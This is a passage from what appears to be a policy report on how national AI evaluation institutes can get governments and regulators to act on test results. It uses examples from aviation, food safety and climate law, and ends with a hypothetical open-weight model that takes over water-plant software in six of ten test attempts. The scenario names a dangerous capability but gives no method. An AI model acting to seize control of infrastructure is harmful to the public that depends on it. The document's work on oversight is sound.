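These numbers describe texts, so they can overstate or understate what happens in practice. A long document divided into many sections produces more records than a short one that imposes a strict duty. The survey also leaves out defence and national security, where an institute's warnings may have more effect than the public can see. Some formally weak rules also work well. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, the consumer agency only recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI. Another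 expert said that the industry resisted at first, but that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves.

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI that is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. This suggests that a smaller state could have a practical way to act on test results through its regulators. The state may have no power over a model's foreign developer, but its regulators already have power over the banks, hospitals and water companies that use the model.

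### Should the tester also be the regulator?

Some people want to keep evaluation and regulation apart. They argue that developers will more readily show an institute their models' weaknesses if it can't fine them for what it finds. They also say its findings will be more credible, because a body that has approved a model has a reason to overlook faults that appear later. According to Wählisch, the German industry association Bitkom wants the new German institute to do research and leave regulation to others. Bitkom's members include companies that a regulator would supervise, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

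Others think findings without consequences will be ignored. Most AI institutes can't compel a company to do anything. Wählisch points out that a company can even mention government testing in its own report without saying what the testers found, how the company responded or whether the testers thought the response was adequate. The institute's name then reassures customers whatever the result was. Schwab and colleagues similarly conclude that evaluators outside the EU lack authority more than technical skill.

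Aviation shows that findings can have consequences even when the body that produces them isn't the regulator. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but doesn't regulate airlines. If it did, it would sometimes have to investigate its own rules. Another agency regulates airlines and can ground an unsafe type of aircraft. Similarly, the EU's food safety authority assesses risks, while the European Commission and national governments decide what to allow.

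Anthropic kept cooperating with the EU after the AI Office began to use its powers, so there is also limited evidence so far that legal powers will drive developers away.

For most smaller states, a separate evaluator with firm links to existing regulators is probably the best arrangement. Giving the evaluator power over foreign developers would add little, because a small country could rarely enforce an order to change a model. The power to order a hospital to recalibrate its triage tool is more useful, and a health regulator usually has it already. In a country without such a regulator, one body may have to do both jobs. It could at least have one team test the tool and another decide what the hospital must do.

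### Four ways to make findings harder to ignore

A government can leave a decision to ministers or regulators and still make it awkward for them to do nothing. Other fields have tried at least four ways of doing this.

**A duty to reply.** The American transport secretary has 90 days to answer each safety recommendation that the National Transportation Safety Board sends to the department. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. Both the recommendation and the reply are public. In the EU, anyone who receives a recommendation from a national air accident investigator also has 90 days to report what they have done or why they have done nothing. A minister can still give bad reasons under such a duty, but those reasons will be on record. The duty works best when the evaluator asks for something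 specific, such as a new alert threshold in a triage tool by June, because a vague request is easier to answer without committing to anything.

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 gives the Climate Change Committee, an expert body that advises on emissions, the right to report directly to Parliament. The committee presents a progress report each year, and the government has to respond to Parliament by 15 October. The Danish technology office could ask to present its results to parliamentary committees, and did so in most projects. It also held hearings, often between two readings of a bill, when members could still change the text.

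The Flemish institute could ask for a hearing too, but the committee didn't have to respond to its report. The institute also depended on parliament for its budget, and Ganzevles and van Est report that the risk of cuts kept it from taking a bolder part in public debates. A right to speak is therefore more useful to an evaluator with several years of secure funding.

Under EU food law, a national authority that learns of a serious health risk from food must notify the European Commission immediately, and the Commission passes the warning to the other countries. The referral is automatic, so no minister has to decide whether to send the warning. The nearest equivalent for AI is the formal alert that the EU's scientific panel can send to the AI Office, but the panel chooses whether to send it and the office chooses whether to act.

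A country outside the EU could also send its findings to the AI Office. Schwab and colleagues suggest that such a country keep a database of serious incidents, using the EU's categories of harm, and share it with the office. The office could then use its powers over the developer, but the country would have no say in whether it did.

Automatic referral needs a clear threshold, because false alarms waste money and erode trust. Suppose an institute runs 40 tests a year. Two reveal a real danger, and each of the other 38 has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The institute would send about two false warnings a year along with the two real ones. If it sent a warning only after a second tester confirmed the result with new tasks, and the two testers' mistakes were unrelated, it would send 38 × 0.05² ≈ 0.1 false warnings a year, or about one every ten years. This assumes that both testers always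 catch a real danger, which is optimistic, so the institute should also tell the regulator informally about worrying results that it couldn't repeat.

The EU's food safety authority has to publish its scientific opinions promptly, including the views of experts who disagreed. It can keep some commercial information confidential, but not its conclusions about foreseeable effects on health. An AI evaluator could follow the same principle by always publishing whether a model has a dangerous skill. For security reasons, it should withhold only details that would help someone use the skill, and it should publish those once the danger has passed, for example when a supplier has fixed a flaw.

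Britain's AI Security Institute publishes a great deal, although it has none of these rights in law. Because this practice depends on the present minister, it may end when a new one takes office.

### One test result in two institutes

Suppose two countries each have an institute with eight testers, and both institutes examine a new open-weight model on 1 March. Each institute has an isolated copy of the software that runs its country's water plants. Last year's models failed every attempt to take control of this software, but the new model succeeds in six of ten.

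The first institute has all four rights. A second tester repeats the attack with a fresh copy of the software and gets a similar result by 4 March. The institute sends the full report to the water regulator and the cybersecurity agency that day, as the law requires, and tells the software's supplier and the minister. The regulator orders plants with remote access to disconnect it until the supplier has fixed the flaw. It doesn't need the developer's consent, since it already supervises the plants.

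On 1 April the institute publishes the success rate and the type of software at risk, but withholds the method of attack. A parliamentary committee questions the director that month. The minister has 60 days from publication to reply, and announces on 30 May that the government will pay for new equipment at the large plants but not at the smallest ones, which it considers too expensive to upgrade. The committee may think this is a mistake, but it knows which plants remain exposed and can raise the matter in the next budget.

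The second institute is a unit in a digital ministry and has none of these rights. Its director sends the same result to a senior official, who sensibly asks how closely the copy resembles a real plant. Answering takes the institute three weeks. The minister is about to announce a partnership with the model's developer, so the minister's office asks for a joint statement with the company before anyone circulates the report. Another ministry is responsible for water, and nobody has a duty to inform it. In June the water regulator hears at a conference that models are getting better at hacking, but not that one of them can take over the software in its plants.

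Each delay in the second country had an explanation, and nobody lied. A good official might have phoned the water regulator on the first day, and the plants would have been as safe as those in the first country. But if nobody makes that call, parliament can't ask why, because it doesn't know the test took place.

The first institute also takes a risk by acting so quickly. If its copy of the software differed in some important way from what the real plants use, the regulator would have disconnected the plants for nothing. The institute would have to publish a correction, and plant operators might be slower to respond to its next warning.
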